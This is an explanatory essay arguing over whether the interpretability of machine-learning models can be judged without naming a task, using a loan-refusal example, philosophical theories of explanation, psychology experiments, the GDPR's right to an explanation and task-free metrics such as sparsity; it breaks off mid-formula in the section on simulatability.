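# Why interpretability cannot be measured without naming a task

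## What is claimed when interpretability is tied to an end-task

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which people can understand what a model does and why. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to past examples, a process called training. A bank's loan model, for instance, uses facts such as an applicant's income, debts and late payments to estimate the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Some such models combine hundreds of inputs in ways that even their builders cannot follow, and a large research field is devoted to explaining them.

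Interpretability papers often describe one model as more interpretable than another, or one explanation as better than another, without saying for whom or for what purpose. Since 2016, some researchers have argued that these claims are incomplete, and that anyone who calls an explanation good has to say who receives it and in what circumstances, what that person is trying to do with it, and how to measure whether they succeed.

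An explanation, here, is information about a model's behaviour or inner workings that someone (or another program) receives in addition to the model's output. An interpretability method is either a procedure that produces explanations or a kind of model simple enough to need none, such as a short decision tree. Among the explanations themselves a few forms recur:

- A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to an output. SHAP, a widely used method, leaves inputs out over many rounds and combines the resulting changes.
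- A surrogate is a second, simpler model that approximates the first, either everywhere or, as with the method LIME, only in the neighbourhood of one case.
- An explanation by example points to past cases that resemble the one at hand. Its close relative, the counterfactual, describes a small change to the input that would have altered the output.
- Labelled internal features come from inside the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, as a few active features out of many. A person or another program then labels them.

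### One loan model and three people

Suppose a loan model predicts a 14% chance that an applicant will default, compared with 6% for the average applicant, and the bank rejects everyone above 10%. A fully accurate feature attribution assigns four points of the eight-point difference to her short credit history, three to her high ratio of debt to credit limits, and one point to her two late payments.

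The applicant wants a loan. She can do nothing about the largest item on the list except wait. She can change the second, her debt ratio, but the list doesn't show how far it would have to fall to bring her under 10%, or whether any fall would be enough. A counterfactual such as "with a debt ratio of 30% and no late payments, the model would have returned 9%" would help her much more.

An auditor who suspects the bank of discrimination has a different problem with the same list, because it covers one person and the auditor is looking for differences between groups. The auditor needs to know which inputs make approval rates differ between groups across thousands of applications, and these may not be the inputs that weigh most in any single refusal.

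Finally, the engineer is looking for a fault. Suppose one branch recorded missing account histories as histories of zero months. The top item on the list, though useless to the applicant, is then the clue, and the engineer would also like to see a few similar past cases with the same zeros. Similar cases are nearly worthless to the applicant. According to *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019), a remark that one person's credit score resembled another's might help an engineer but has "little to no value" for the person who wanted the loan.

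Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) worked through a similar case in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, which presents IBM's open-source toolkit of explanation methods. They gave the refused applicant a contrastive method, which looks for the factors that kept the decision from going the other way. They gave a loan officer checking a recommendation similar past applicants, and a bank executive who wants general assurance a surrogate. They chose these matches by judgement rather than by testing. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) gives an overview of a study that did run tests, by an American non-profit centre and two Stanford economists. The researchers built four credit-card models, from a logistic regression with some forty inputs to a neural network with several hundred, and applied tools from seven companies and several open-source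 tools to them. They tested whether changing the inputs a tool had marked as important moved the model's predictions more than changing random or merely correlated inputs. They ran versions of the test for three legal duties: giving reasons to refused applicants, complying with discrimination law, and managing the risk that a model is unsound. These correspond closely to the applicant, the auditor and the engineer. Some tools were reliable and some were not, and no single tool was best for all three duties. The tests mostly measured whether a tool found the right inputs, not whether applicants or auditors did any better as a result. FinRegLab calls this further quality usability, and considers it perhaps the most critical in the end but harder to define and evaluate.

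### Context, end-task and downstream metric

Three terms help describe the example precisely. The *context* is who receives the explanation, what they already know, what else they can see, and how much time they have. The *end-task* is what the explanation is meant to help them do. The *downstream metric* is the number used to judge success at the end-task. Changing any one of these while keeping the other two fixed can change which explanation is best.

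First, context can change which explanation works better. Suppose the end-task is to win approval on a second application, measured by the share of people who succeed within a year. FinRegLab describes a model in which late mortgage payments signal much greater risk when the mortgage balance is high. An explanation that names this combination is more precise than one that names late payments alone. A debt adviser with the whole credit file open could use the extra precision. An applicant reading only the notice might conclude that she should pay down the mortgage first, fall behind on her other loans, and end up worse off than if the notice had named only late payments.

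The same applicant needs a different explanation if she wants to contest the refusal instead of applying again. Advice on lowering her debts no longer helps. She needs to know which facts the model relied on, so that she can show that one of the two late payments never happened. The bank has its own end-task, which is to comply with the law. American lenders must give specific principal reasons for a refusal, although the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, prescribes no particular number of them. FinRegLab notes that lenders also need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The bare list of account history, debt ratio and late payments could therefore be all the explanation the bank needs. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports that some analysts complain that such notices rarely give the people who receive them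 anything they can act on.

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) trained a credit-scoring model with more than 500 inputs on credit-bureau data for over 200,000 borrowers. They imagined an auditor, a regulator who cannot inspect the model and sees only a linear summary of it in terms of a few variables. The regulator uses that summary to restrict which models the lender may choose. Without this restriction, the lender would approve non-minority applicants at a rate 4.5 percentage points higher than minority applicants. The gap fell to 0.9 points with a summary built from the variables that best reproduce the score on average, and to nearly zero with one built from the variables most related to differences between the groups. A regulator worried about defaults in a recession would want yet another set of variables. The regulators are hypothetical, but the result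 shows that an explanation made for a particular task can beat a general-purpose one, even though the general-purpose summary removed most of the gap.

The metric matters even when everybody agrees on the task. A lender searching for a less discriminatory model can measure discrimination by the ratio of two groups' approval rates, or by the difference between their average scores in standard deviations. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) found in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that the best automated search tool depended on the type of model and the measure of adverse impact. Those tools look for fairer models rather than explain them, but the choice of metric can also change which explanation does best. A short, rough list may be best if the engineer's metric is faults found in the first hour, while a slow, thorough one may be best if the metric is the share of all faults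 found by the end of the month.

### Where the claim came from

The idea took its present form in three papers and talks within about a year. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers gave varied reasons for wanting interpretable models: trust, clues about causes, confidence that a model will work in new settings, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. The properties said to make a model interpretable varied too. Some concerned transparency, or how the model works: whether a person can step through the whole calculation, whether each part has an intuitive meaning, and whether the training procedure behaves predictably. Others concerned explanations added after the fact. Lipton concluded that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept".

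Lipton tested this on the common belief that linear models (weighted sums of the inputs) are more interpretable than deep neural networks. He found the belief uncontroversial if interpretability means that the training procedure is well understood. It fails, however, when a linear model has too many inputs for anyone to survey, or when its inputs are so elaborately constructed that their weights mean nothing to a reader. He therefore proposed that any assertion about interpretability "should fix a specific definition". This does not always require naming a task. On his account, a form of transparency can be shown directly once somebody has defined it. Only for explanations after the fact did he ask authors to fix an objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it. He also remarked that little published work dealt with contesting a decision, which was by then an active issue in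 European law. In a short sequel, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) came closer to asking for a task, complaining that researchers "fail to ask what end the proposed interpretability serves."

In *Why Interpretability*, a 2016 workshop talk, the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez compared wanting interpretability to wanting "good predictions", which is reasonable but too vague to act on. A bank that wants good predictions has to decide whether it means the highest average accuracy or, say, the fewest missed defaulters, and different models may be best for each. She suggested that interpretability also covers several distinct objectives, each with its own natural test.

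In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human, and asked how to measure it. They argued that the need for explanations arises from goals that people have not fully specified, and sorted possible tests of interpretability into three kinds.

*Application-grounded* evaluation has real people do the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation; in the loan case, refused applicants receive it and researchers count later approvals. Researchers judge the explanation "in the context of its end-task", for instance by whether people find more errors. These experiments provide strong evidence but are expensive to run. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted them to include explanations written by humans as a comparison.

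*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task. They can be laypeople with no experience of the real task, such as applying for a loan. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no experiments with people. The researcher chooses a formal proxy for explanation quality, such as how few inputs an explanation mentions, and optimises that proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate when experiments with people had already validated the proxy, when a method was still immature, or when such experiments would be unethical.

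They linked the three with the rule that the claim should match the evaluation. Researchers need an experiment with loan applicants, or with people doing something closely similar, to claim that an explanation helps applicants, but not to claim only that an algorithm finds shorter explanations. They also hypothesized that two tasks may call for similar explanations if they share features such as the time available, the user's expertise, and whether the question concerns one decision or the whole model. They hoped that results for many methods on many tasks would show which of these features matter.

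However, in discussing simplified tests, the same paper asks "how we can evaluate the quality of an explanation without a specific end-goal", and it recommends human-grounded tests for studying more general notions of quality. This recommendation evidently assumes that there is something general to study. Writers who cite the paper for the view that explanations are good only relative to a task sometimes claim more than it does.

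The complaint still applies nearly a decade later. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three large conferences in 2023 and 2024. By that count, 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined any objective for explanations, and 11% included a study with users. The classification is rough, since it was checked against the researchers' own answers on a sample of only 25 and agreed in 88% of them, but the gap between 77% and 11% is too wide for this to matter much.

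### Three claims and one argument

"Interpretability needs a task" can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in what it would take to establish them.

1. The weak claim: a score for an explanation does not mean much until someone says what the explanation is for.
2. The middle claim: no single ranking of explanations, or of the methods that produce them, holds for all tasks.
3. The strong claim: the word "interpretable" has no content apart from tasks. To call a model interpretable is to say that people can do some particular thing with it, and there is nothing further to be right or wrong about.

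A little notation helps with the middle claim. Call a combination of context, end-task and downstream metric a setting *k*, and let *P*(*e*, *k*) be the performance people reach in that setting with explanation *e*. A task-free measure is a score *s*(*e*) in which *k* does not appear. Suppose that two explanations *a* and *b* change places between two settings:

*P*(*a*, *k*₁) > *P*(*b*, *k*₁), but *P*(*a*, *k*₂) < *P*(*b*, *k*₂).

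Whichever of the two *s* ranks higher, it gets their order wrong in one of the settings. A single reversal is enough to prove the middle claim. FinRegLab's finding that no tool did best on every duty is such a reversal, if we accept its tests as the measure of performance. Even if the middle claim is true, some explanations may be worse than others in every setting (a list of randomly chosen inputs, for example), and a task-free score might still order most pairs correctly in most settings.

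Even if no ranking of models by interpretability holds for every task, the strong claim that interpretability cannot be measured without naming a task does not follow. No ranking of knives holds for bread, fish and rope, but sharpness is still a real property of a knife, and we can measure it without specifying what the knife will cut.

Recent advocates mostly do not make the strong claim. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) requires that an interpretation be useful to specific people for a specific task, but separately requires that it reflect how the model reaches its decisions. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging research by the decisions it makes possible outside the field, but adds that exploratory work without any such result also has value. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods that promise to be useful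 to someone, but exempt research whose main purpose is scientific understanding. *Unpacking the Black Box*, written by economists, comes nearer to the strong claim, stating that explaining a model "inherently requires an understanding of the objectives" of the explanation.

The argument behind all of these positions runs roughly as follows.

1. People want explanations for the sake of something beyond the explanations themselves.
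2. An explanation that serves one purpose can fail another.
3. No property that one can measure without naming a purpose tracks usefulness across purposes.
4. So a judgement that an explanation is good, made without naming a purpose, is no reliable guide to whether it will do what anyone wants of it.

Lipton gives the usual reason for the first premise. Researchers can score any predictive model using only its predictions and the true answers, so people who also ask for an interpretation must care about something those scores don't measure. The loan example illustrates the second premise, which implies the middle claim if "fail" means "do worse than some rival that it beat elsewhere". The third premise goes well beyond the second. One reversal shows that a task-free score is wrong in some setting, but a score that was right in nineteen settings out of twenty would be compatible with the second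 premise and a counterexample to the third. The weak claim depends on whether such a score exists, which is a question for experiments. The strong claim depends on a stricter version of the first premise, that people use "understanding a model" to mean only being able to do particular things with it.

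## Explanations as answers to someone's question

Long before there were machine-learning models to explain, philosophers disagreed about whether an explanation can be good in itself or only good for somebody. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, set out one of the most influential theories of the twentieth century. It treated an explanation as a deductive argument from general laws and particular facts to a statement of what happened. For example, a metal wire expanded because metals expand when heated and somebody heated this wire. Whether this argument explains the expansion depends on its logic and the truth of its premises, not on who asked or what they already knew.

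Hempel and Oppenheim deliberately left the asker out of their account of explanation. They argued that a theory gains nothing by requiring explanations to produce understanding. If understanding is a feeling of familiarity, it varies from person to person and does not belong in a theory of science. If it is something objective, anyone who knows the right deductive argument already has it.

The loan refusal from the previous section has an explanation that fits this account very well. The model's complete formula serves as the law. Together with the applicant's recorded income, debts and payments, and the bank's rule of rejecting everyone above 10%, it entails that the bank refuses her. Every premise is true and none is missing. But she would learn almost nothing from a page of several hundred weights, although an engineer with a computer might learn a good deal.

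### Topic, contrast and relevance

Bas van Fraassen's account of explanation in *The Scientific Image* (1980) starts from the why-question. Such a question has a topic, the fact to be explained, and a contrast class, the alternatives the asker has in mind. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) repeats his example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The contrast class is other people who could have eaten it if the stress is on "Adam", and other things he could have eaten if the stress is on "apple".

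A why-question also has a relevance relation, which is how an answer must bear on the topic to count as an answer. Suppose someone asks why blood circulates through the body, rather than not circulating. One answer is that the heart pumps it through the arteries, and another is that blood brings oxygen to the tissues. Both answers address the same topic and contrast, but the first gives a mechanism and the second a function.

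Suppose the loan applicant asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her. She is comparing her refusal with an approval of the same person, so a good answer is a change that would have lowered her estimate from 14% to 10% or less, such as a lower debt ratio and no late payments. Now suppose she asks why the bank refused her rather than her brother, who applied in the same week. He has the same debt ratio and two late payments of his own, but his credit history goes back fifteen years, and the model's estimate for him was 8%. Her debt ratio and late payments don't explain the difference between them, but her short credit history does. Both answers are true of the same refusal by the same model, but the one about her credit history was no use to her when she wanted to know how to get approved.

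The feature attribution in the loan example doesn't quite answer either question. It divides the eight-point gap between her 14% and the average applicant's 6% among the features, so it explains why she got 14% rather than 6%, without reference to the bank's cutoff.

Van Fraassen also proposed three tests for comparing answers. An answer is better if it is more probable given what we already know, if it favours the topic more strongly over the alternatives, and if it makes a rival answer redundant but is not made redundant by it. He gave no way of combining these tests and admitted that the account was incomplete. Harding and colleagues point out that the redundancy test always ranks later points in a causal chain higher. In the loan case, it would rank "because the model returned 14%" above anything about the applicant's debts, since once we know the score, we learn nothing more from her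 debts about whether the bank refused her.

### Whether anything can count as an explanation

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limits on the relevance relation. If context can supply any relation, a contrived one can turn any true statement into an explanation of any fact. Somebody could stipulate a relation that links the number of letters in a surname to credit decisions, and "because her surname has seven letters" would then be a relevant answer to the applicant's question, even if the model's data never included surnames. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, similarly complains that van Fraassen's theory leaves explanation without any objectivity.

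Harding and colleagues reply by fixing the relation, so that every answer must cite an actual cause of the fact, and letting context determine everything else. This requirement excludes the surname, as well as statements that are informative but don't explain anything. In an example of Salmon's, learning that a man takes birth-control pills might make someone less surprised that he isn't pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

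Harding and colleagues use the same idea to reinterpret an example that van Fraassen took from the philosopher N. R. Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a physician gives the cause of death as haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake, and a civic planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen concluded that explanations have no common core. Harding and colleagues reply that all four people cite parts of a single causal history, and that each picks the part their audience needs. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the victim's internal injuries would be unhelpful, even though she is a physician.

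This reply is unusually easy to apply to machine-learning models, because an engineer can change an input, run the model again and see whether the output changes. But it rules out answers about purposes unless we restate them as causes. For example, "to keep losses down" has to become "the bank wanted to keep losses down, so it set the cutoff at 10%".

Another reply comes from psychology. *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) uses experiments to argue that a person's task limits which relations count. The paper concedes that more traditional theories could accommodate the results, for instance if the task affects only which part of a complete explanation people pick out. This is the weaker of the two replies to Kitcher and Salmon. It shows that people's standards vary in an orderly way, but Saturn's position is relevant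 to an astrologer's task, so something other than the task has to determine whether Saturn contributed to the refusal.

The objection therefore shows that context decides which true answer a person wants, but not whether an answer is true. The applicant, the auditor and the engineer need different facts about the loan model, but if the model ignores surnames, it ignores them no matter who is asking. Their different needs support the middle claim of the previous section, that no single ranking of explanations holds for every task. The strong claim is harder to defend, because researchers can at least check whether an explanation is accurate about the model without knowing who will receive it.

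A short linear summary of a complicated model is never exactly true of it. The size of the error doesn't depend on how the summary is used, but whether the summary is close enough does. An error of one percentage point hardly matters to an applicant at 14%, but could matter a great deal to one at 10.5%.

### Ratings that change with the task

Vasilyeva and colleagues tested whether people judge the same explanation differently depending on what they need it for. In their first experiment, 412 people recruited online read about 16 fictional organisms and objects. One was the glenta, a microorganism whose light-seeking receptors make it rise to the ocean's surface by day, where it replenishes its oxygen. Participants then rated an answer to the question of why a particular specimen rises, from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). The answer cited the specimen's category (it's a glenta, and glentas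 rise), the cause (the receptors) or the function (replenishing oxygen), or was circular (some things can rise to the surface).

Some participants only gave ratings. The rest knew that after each rating they would guess whether a new, hidden item had the same property. Depending on their group, they would learn the hidden item's category, whether it shared the cause, or whether it shared the function. Everybody read the same descriptions, and the explanations repeated facts from those descriptions, so no group knew more than another. The average ratings for the three groups with a guessing task were as follows.

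| What people would use to guess | Category explanation | Causal explanation | Functional explanation | Circular explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 4.03 | 7.46 | 7.27 | 2.04 |
| Cause | 3.64 | 7.44 | 6.57 | 1.85 |
| Function | 3.52 | 6.64 | 7.49 | 1.97 |

People who expected to reason from causes preferred causal explanations to functional ones, and people who expected to reason from functions preferred the reverse. This is the kind of reversal that proves the middle claim, although it appeared in ratings rather than in performance. But the table also shows that much of the ranking was stable across tasks, with circular explanations last in every group and category explanations second to last. Partial eta squared, which measures how much variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside, was 0.77 for the type of explanation and 0.04 for the interaction between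 type and task. Vasilyeva and colleagues suggest that the stable preferences reflect what is useful across people's usual tasks, and that the current task adjusts them slightly.

A new task might merely change which question people think they are answering, so the second experiment, with 496 people, spelled out the contrast: why does this refrigerator get colder when food is close to spoiling, rather than staying as it was? Participants now played a museum assistant who had to group the exhibits, work out what produced their features, or work out what the features were for. Causal explanations averaged 7.29 among people looking for causes and 6.19 among people looking for functions, while functional explanations averaged 6.90 and 7.52 respectively. The effect was no longer statistically significant for category explanations. The researchers excluded another 317 people for failing a memory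 check, a large number compared with the 496 they kept.

In the third experiment, some of the 246 participants learned from feedback that either causes or functions were the better guide to correct guesses. Those who had found causes useful gave causal explanations an average rating of 7.97, compared with 6.78 from those who had found functions useful. Finding functions useful did not raise the ratings of functional explanations in the same way. Drawing attention to causes or functions without making them useful had no effect on the ratings. This suggests that usefulness matters rather than prominence, though the difference between the two procedures was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.098).

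All three experiments measured how good an explanation seemed. In the first, the researchers collected people's guesses only to keep them focused on the task and did not analyse them, so the results don't show whether the explanations people preferred helped them guess. *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective* (Lombrozo and Liquin, 2023) reviews related work and finds that people are more satisfied with explanations that seem to support useful learning, but that these impressions are imperfect.

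### Accounts of explainable AI

Tim Miller did the most to bring this literature into computer science, with his 2019 survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He reported that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, select one or two causes out of many, and treat explaining as a kind of conversation. In an earlier paper, he and his colleagues complained that AI researchers mostly build explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users, a problem they called "the inmates running the asylum".

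Páez agrees with Miller and goes further, arguing that the field should aim for understanding instead of traditional explanations. Traditional explanations must be true, and he thinks true explanations of individual decisions are unattainable for opaque models, because even someone who examined all the weights and training data would not understand a specific decision. The standard for understanding is less strict. Scientists understand gases through idealised models that are literally false, and a simple approximation of a neural network might help people understand it in the same way. He adds that physics students are expected to become physicists eventually, but doctors and parole officers who use a model are not expected to become computer scientists, so explanations have to suit the knowledge they have. Trust also varies from person to person, because trusting an output means deciding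 to act on it, and people differ in their goals and in the risks they will accept.

Páez is probably too pessimistic about truth. Perhaps nobody can grasp everything that led a large network to refuse a loan, but there is a true answer to whether it would have approved the applicant with a lower debt ratio, and anyone with access can find it by running the network again. His account also makes explanations relative to a person but not to a task. On his view, two doctors with the same training could understand a model equally well, whatever each of them did with it.

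*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz 2022) makes the task explicit. It starts from the principle that a rational person should adopt those means, and only those, that further a given end. To choose a method of explanation, which Buchholz calls an instrument, one has to specify the topic (what to explain), the stakeholder (who will receive the explanation) and the goal (why they want it). One instrument can suit different ends, and one end can allow several instruments, but the more precisely someone states the end, the fewer instruments remain suitable. When one end serves another, as when someone wants to understand a refusal in order to contest it, one chooses the instrument by working backwards from the final goal. Here Buchholz draws on Krishnan's argument that interpretability is a means to other ends.

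According to Buchholz, naming the stakeholder is not enough, because people in the same stakeholder role can want different explanations. A loan applicant with no knowledge of machine learning presumably wants to know why her data led to a refusal, and a detailed account of the model's inner workings would not suit that purpose. An applicant interested in machine learning might ask for both.

Buchholz's main example of a mismatch is counterfactual explanations, such as "if your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan". He considers them suitable for contesting a decision but not for getting a different one in future, because they ignore how a person's circumstances affect one another. The counterfactual in the previous section, which relied on a lower debt ratio, has the same problem. An applicant who pays off her oldest credit card and closes it might lower her debts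 but also shorten her recorded credit history, and end up with a score that the counterfactual did not predict. Buchholz reaches these conclusions by analysis and offers no measure of how well a method serves a purpose, so his scheme can exclude plainly unsuitable methods but cannot rank two that both look suitable.

Harding and colleagues do offer a measure, though for explanations in general rather than for AI. They suppose that the listener is uncertain which of several situations is the actual one, *w*, and has to choose an action *a* with a payoff *R*(*a*, *w*). The goodness of a message *m* is the listener's expected payoff after hearing it, minus what it would have been with no explanation:

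Goodness(*m*, *w*) = Σₐ π(*a* | *m*) · *R*(*a*, *w*) − Σₐ π₀(*a*) · *R*(*a*, *w*).

Here π(*a* | *m*) is the probability that the listener chooses *a* after hearing the message *m*, and π₀(*a*) is the probability that the listener chooses *a* without hearing it. The sums run over all available actions. Both probabilities depend on the listener's prior knowledge.

In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby and also has a thatched roof, asks Alice why. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether fires require thatch alone, drought alone, both together, or either one, and he thinks these four possibilities are equally likely. Replacing his roof is worth 0 to him in every case. Keeping it is worth 1 if drought alone causes fires and −1 otherwise. Fires in fact require both, so "because the roof was thatched" and "because there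 was a drought" are both true. Each answer rules out exactly one of the four possibilities, so they are equally informative, but the answer about the thatch is more useful because Bob's decision depends on whether thatch causes fires.

How much more useful the remark about the thatch is than the one about the drought depends on how reliably Bob picks the better option, which the theory represents by a parameter. If we set this parameter to 1 and let Bob take each remark at face value, his chance of replacing the roof is 62% if he hears nothing, 73% if he hears about the thatch, and 58% if he hears about the drought. So the remark about the drought, although true, leaves him slightly worse off than hearing nothing. If Bob always chose the better option, he would replace the roof in all three cases, and neither remark would help him.

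The best explanation for Alice to give depends on what Bob already knows. Suppose he might also move to a wetter area, so that either fact could be useful. If he already knows that drought contributes to fires, Alice does better to mention the thatch. A familiar cause can still be worth mentioning, though. Suppose someone arrives late to meet a friend whose birthday he has forgotten, and asks why the friend is cross. "Because you were late" cites a cause he knew about, but he can infer that the birthday was not the problem, since otherwise the speaker would have mentioned it.

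That inference is safe only if the speaker is trying to help. Harding and colleagues assume a speaker who knows all the causal facts and has no aims except the listener's, and they leave other cases to later work. A lender has aims of its own, so an applicant who reads a notice that mentions only her late payments cannot safely infer that her debts played no part.

When the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide, Harding and colleagues propose using an imagined game in place of the real decision. The listener picks one factor to change and scores according to how likely that change is to alter the fact in question. An explanation is then good if it helps the listener find effective ways of changing things. This provides a way to evaluate an explanation without naming a particular decision, although the result still depends on what the listener knows and on the assumption that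 the listener cares about control.

### A right to an explanation in European law

Sometimes an outside authority determines who is asking for an explanation and for what purpose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Buchholz complained in 2022 that the regulation did not state the purpose of its transparency requirements precisely enough. Judges clarified much of that purpose in 2025.

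In the Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract at ten euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. The information it did supply, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

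An Austrian court had already decided that this was not enough, and a second court had to work out what else the company must give CK. It appointed an expert, who asked for the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also asked for a list of other scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

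The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons. A company therefore cannot meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The deductive explanation at the beginning of this section was complete and true, but it would not satisfy the law for the same reason. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Buchholz had considered counterfactuals suitable for contesting a decision.

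However, the explanation still had to be true as well as useful to the asker. The Court required an account of the "procedure and principles actually applied", and held that the company must explain any difference between the result it reported to CK and the result of the profiling that led to the refusal. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judgment thus specifies the asker and the end-task. It also specifies some of the context, since the explanation has to be intelligible to the person concerned. It sets no downstream metric, such as the share of wrong refusals that people overturn.

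Existing explanation methods may not meet this standard. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which point to similar cases with a different outcome. They collected nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and State and colleagues could not conclude that any one method complied with the GDPR. Whether an explanation seemed to comply depended closely on how far it allowed people to exercise their rights. State and colleagues may have encouraged this finding by assuming from the outset that the right to contest a decision requires an explanation of it. Nine people are also too few to rank the methods, and they were experts judging on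 behalf of applicants, not applicants trying to contest a refusal.

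## Measures of interpretability that name no task

Researchers often score explanations with formulas that take no account of who wants the explanation or why. These formulas are easy to compute, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If one of them tracked usefulness across purposes, the third premise of the argument in the first section would be false, and a good score would be a reason to use an explanation for any purpose.

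Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, collected these formulas, starting from five years of papers at two large machine-learning conferences. Almost all of them measured one of four properties:

- complexity: how much effort an explanation takes to understand, which in practice means how long it is
- faithfulness: how accurately it describes what the model does
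- robustness: how little it changes when the input changes slightly
- homogeneity: whether some other property, such as faithfulness, is equally good for different groups of people.

The survey covers only properties that a computer can calculate, which leaves out simulatability.

A critic can pose the same dilemma for each measure. Some measures leave a choice open, such as whose predictions to test or which inputs to use, and the score means nothing until someone makes that choice from the context. A measure that leaves no choice open measures something other than usefulness.

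### Size and sparsity

The simplest measure is the number of non-zero weights in a linear model, leaves in a decision tree, or features in a list. These counts are relevant to interpretability, since an applicant who receives three hundred feature contributions will probably not read them.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, refined the count so that features with tiny effects don't add to it. Take an explanation that ranks features by importance. Its effective complexity is the smallest number *k* for which

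E[ loss( *f*(*x*), *f*(*x′*) ) ] < ε,

where *f* is the model, *x* is the case to explain, and *x′* shares the top *k* features of *x* but takes random values for the rest. If fixing the applicant's credit history and debt ratio is enough to hold the model's estimate close to 14%, the effective complexity is two. With a stricter tolerance ε it might be three, and how strict to be depends on how close she is to the bank's cutoff.

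Two other measures quantify how evenly an explanation spreads importance over the features. One, also called complexity, is the entropy of the features' shares, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. The other, sparseness, is their Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Neither definition mentions a task. The attribution in the loan example gives credit history, debt ratio and late payments shares of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, so its entropy is 1.4 bits. An explanation that gave late payments a share of 100% would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score. It would be short and easy to follow, but it would be wrong, and an applicant who relied on it would work on the smallest of her problems.

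Counting also doesn't settle which of two different kinds of model is more interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes, the stored examples to which some models compare each new case. Suppose one loan model adds up three weighted inputs. Another stores four past applicants, with twenty facts about each, and predicts that a new applicant will have the same outcome as the one she most resembles. The comparison is three to four if we count weights and prototypes, but three to eighty if we count weights and facts. A loan officer who remembers those four customers well might find the prototypes easier to work with. A refused applicant would learn little from the files of four strangers, but the three weights would show her which changes matter most.

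Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez concluded that no single metric can cover every form of explanation, and proposed separate ones. For explanations by example, they count the examples and measure how poorly these represent the prediction being explained and how much they differ from one another. They compared several methods of choosing six examples per digit for a model that reads rotated handwritten digits. K-medoids chose more representative examples than ProtoDash, scoring 0.04 for unrepresentativeness against 0.70, but less diverse ones, scoring 8.81 for diversity against 11.01. The K-medoids examples could lead a reader to think that a 4 must have an open top, although the model also accepts closed ones. ProtoDash's examples were less typical but suggested that the model might confuse a 7 with a 2, which would be useful to someone looking for errors.

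Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) met the same obstacle on a larger scale in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which they believe is the most extensive comparison of interpretable models so far. They compared nine methods for predicting numbers and seven for sorting cases into two classes, on 216 real datasets. All the methods produce models that researchers usually consider interpretable as they stand, including linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour models. They used sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability among linear models and tree size among decision trees, but saw no consistent and objective way to compare interpretability across these families, so they ranked the methods mainly by how well they predicted. The ranking was stable for predicting numbers but not for classification, and methods that explicitly optimised sparsity took significantly longer to train.

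Size is a more defensible measure of interpretability when the models compared belong to the same family. If two decision trees give the same prediction for every possible input, but one has eight leaves and the other twenty, it is hard to think of a reader or purpose that the larger tree would suit better.

### Simulatability

Simulatability brings in a reader. It is how well a person with the explanation can predict the model's output, which we can write as

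*S*(*e*) = Pr[ *h*(*x*, *e*) = *f*(*x*) ],

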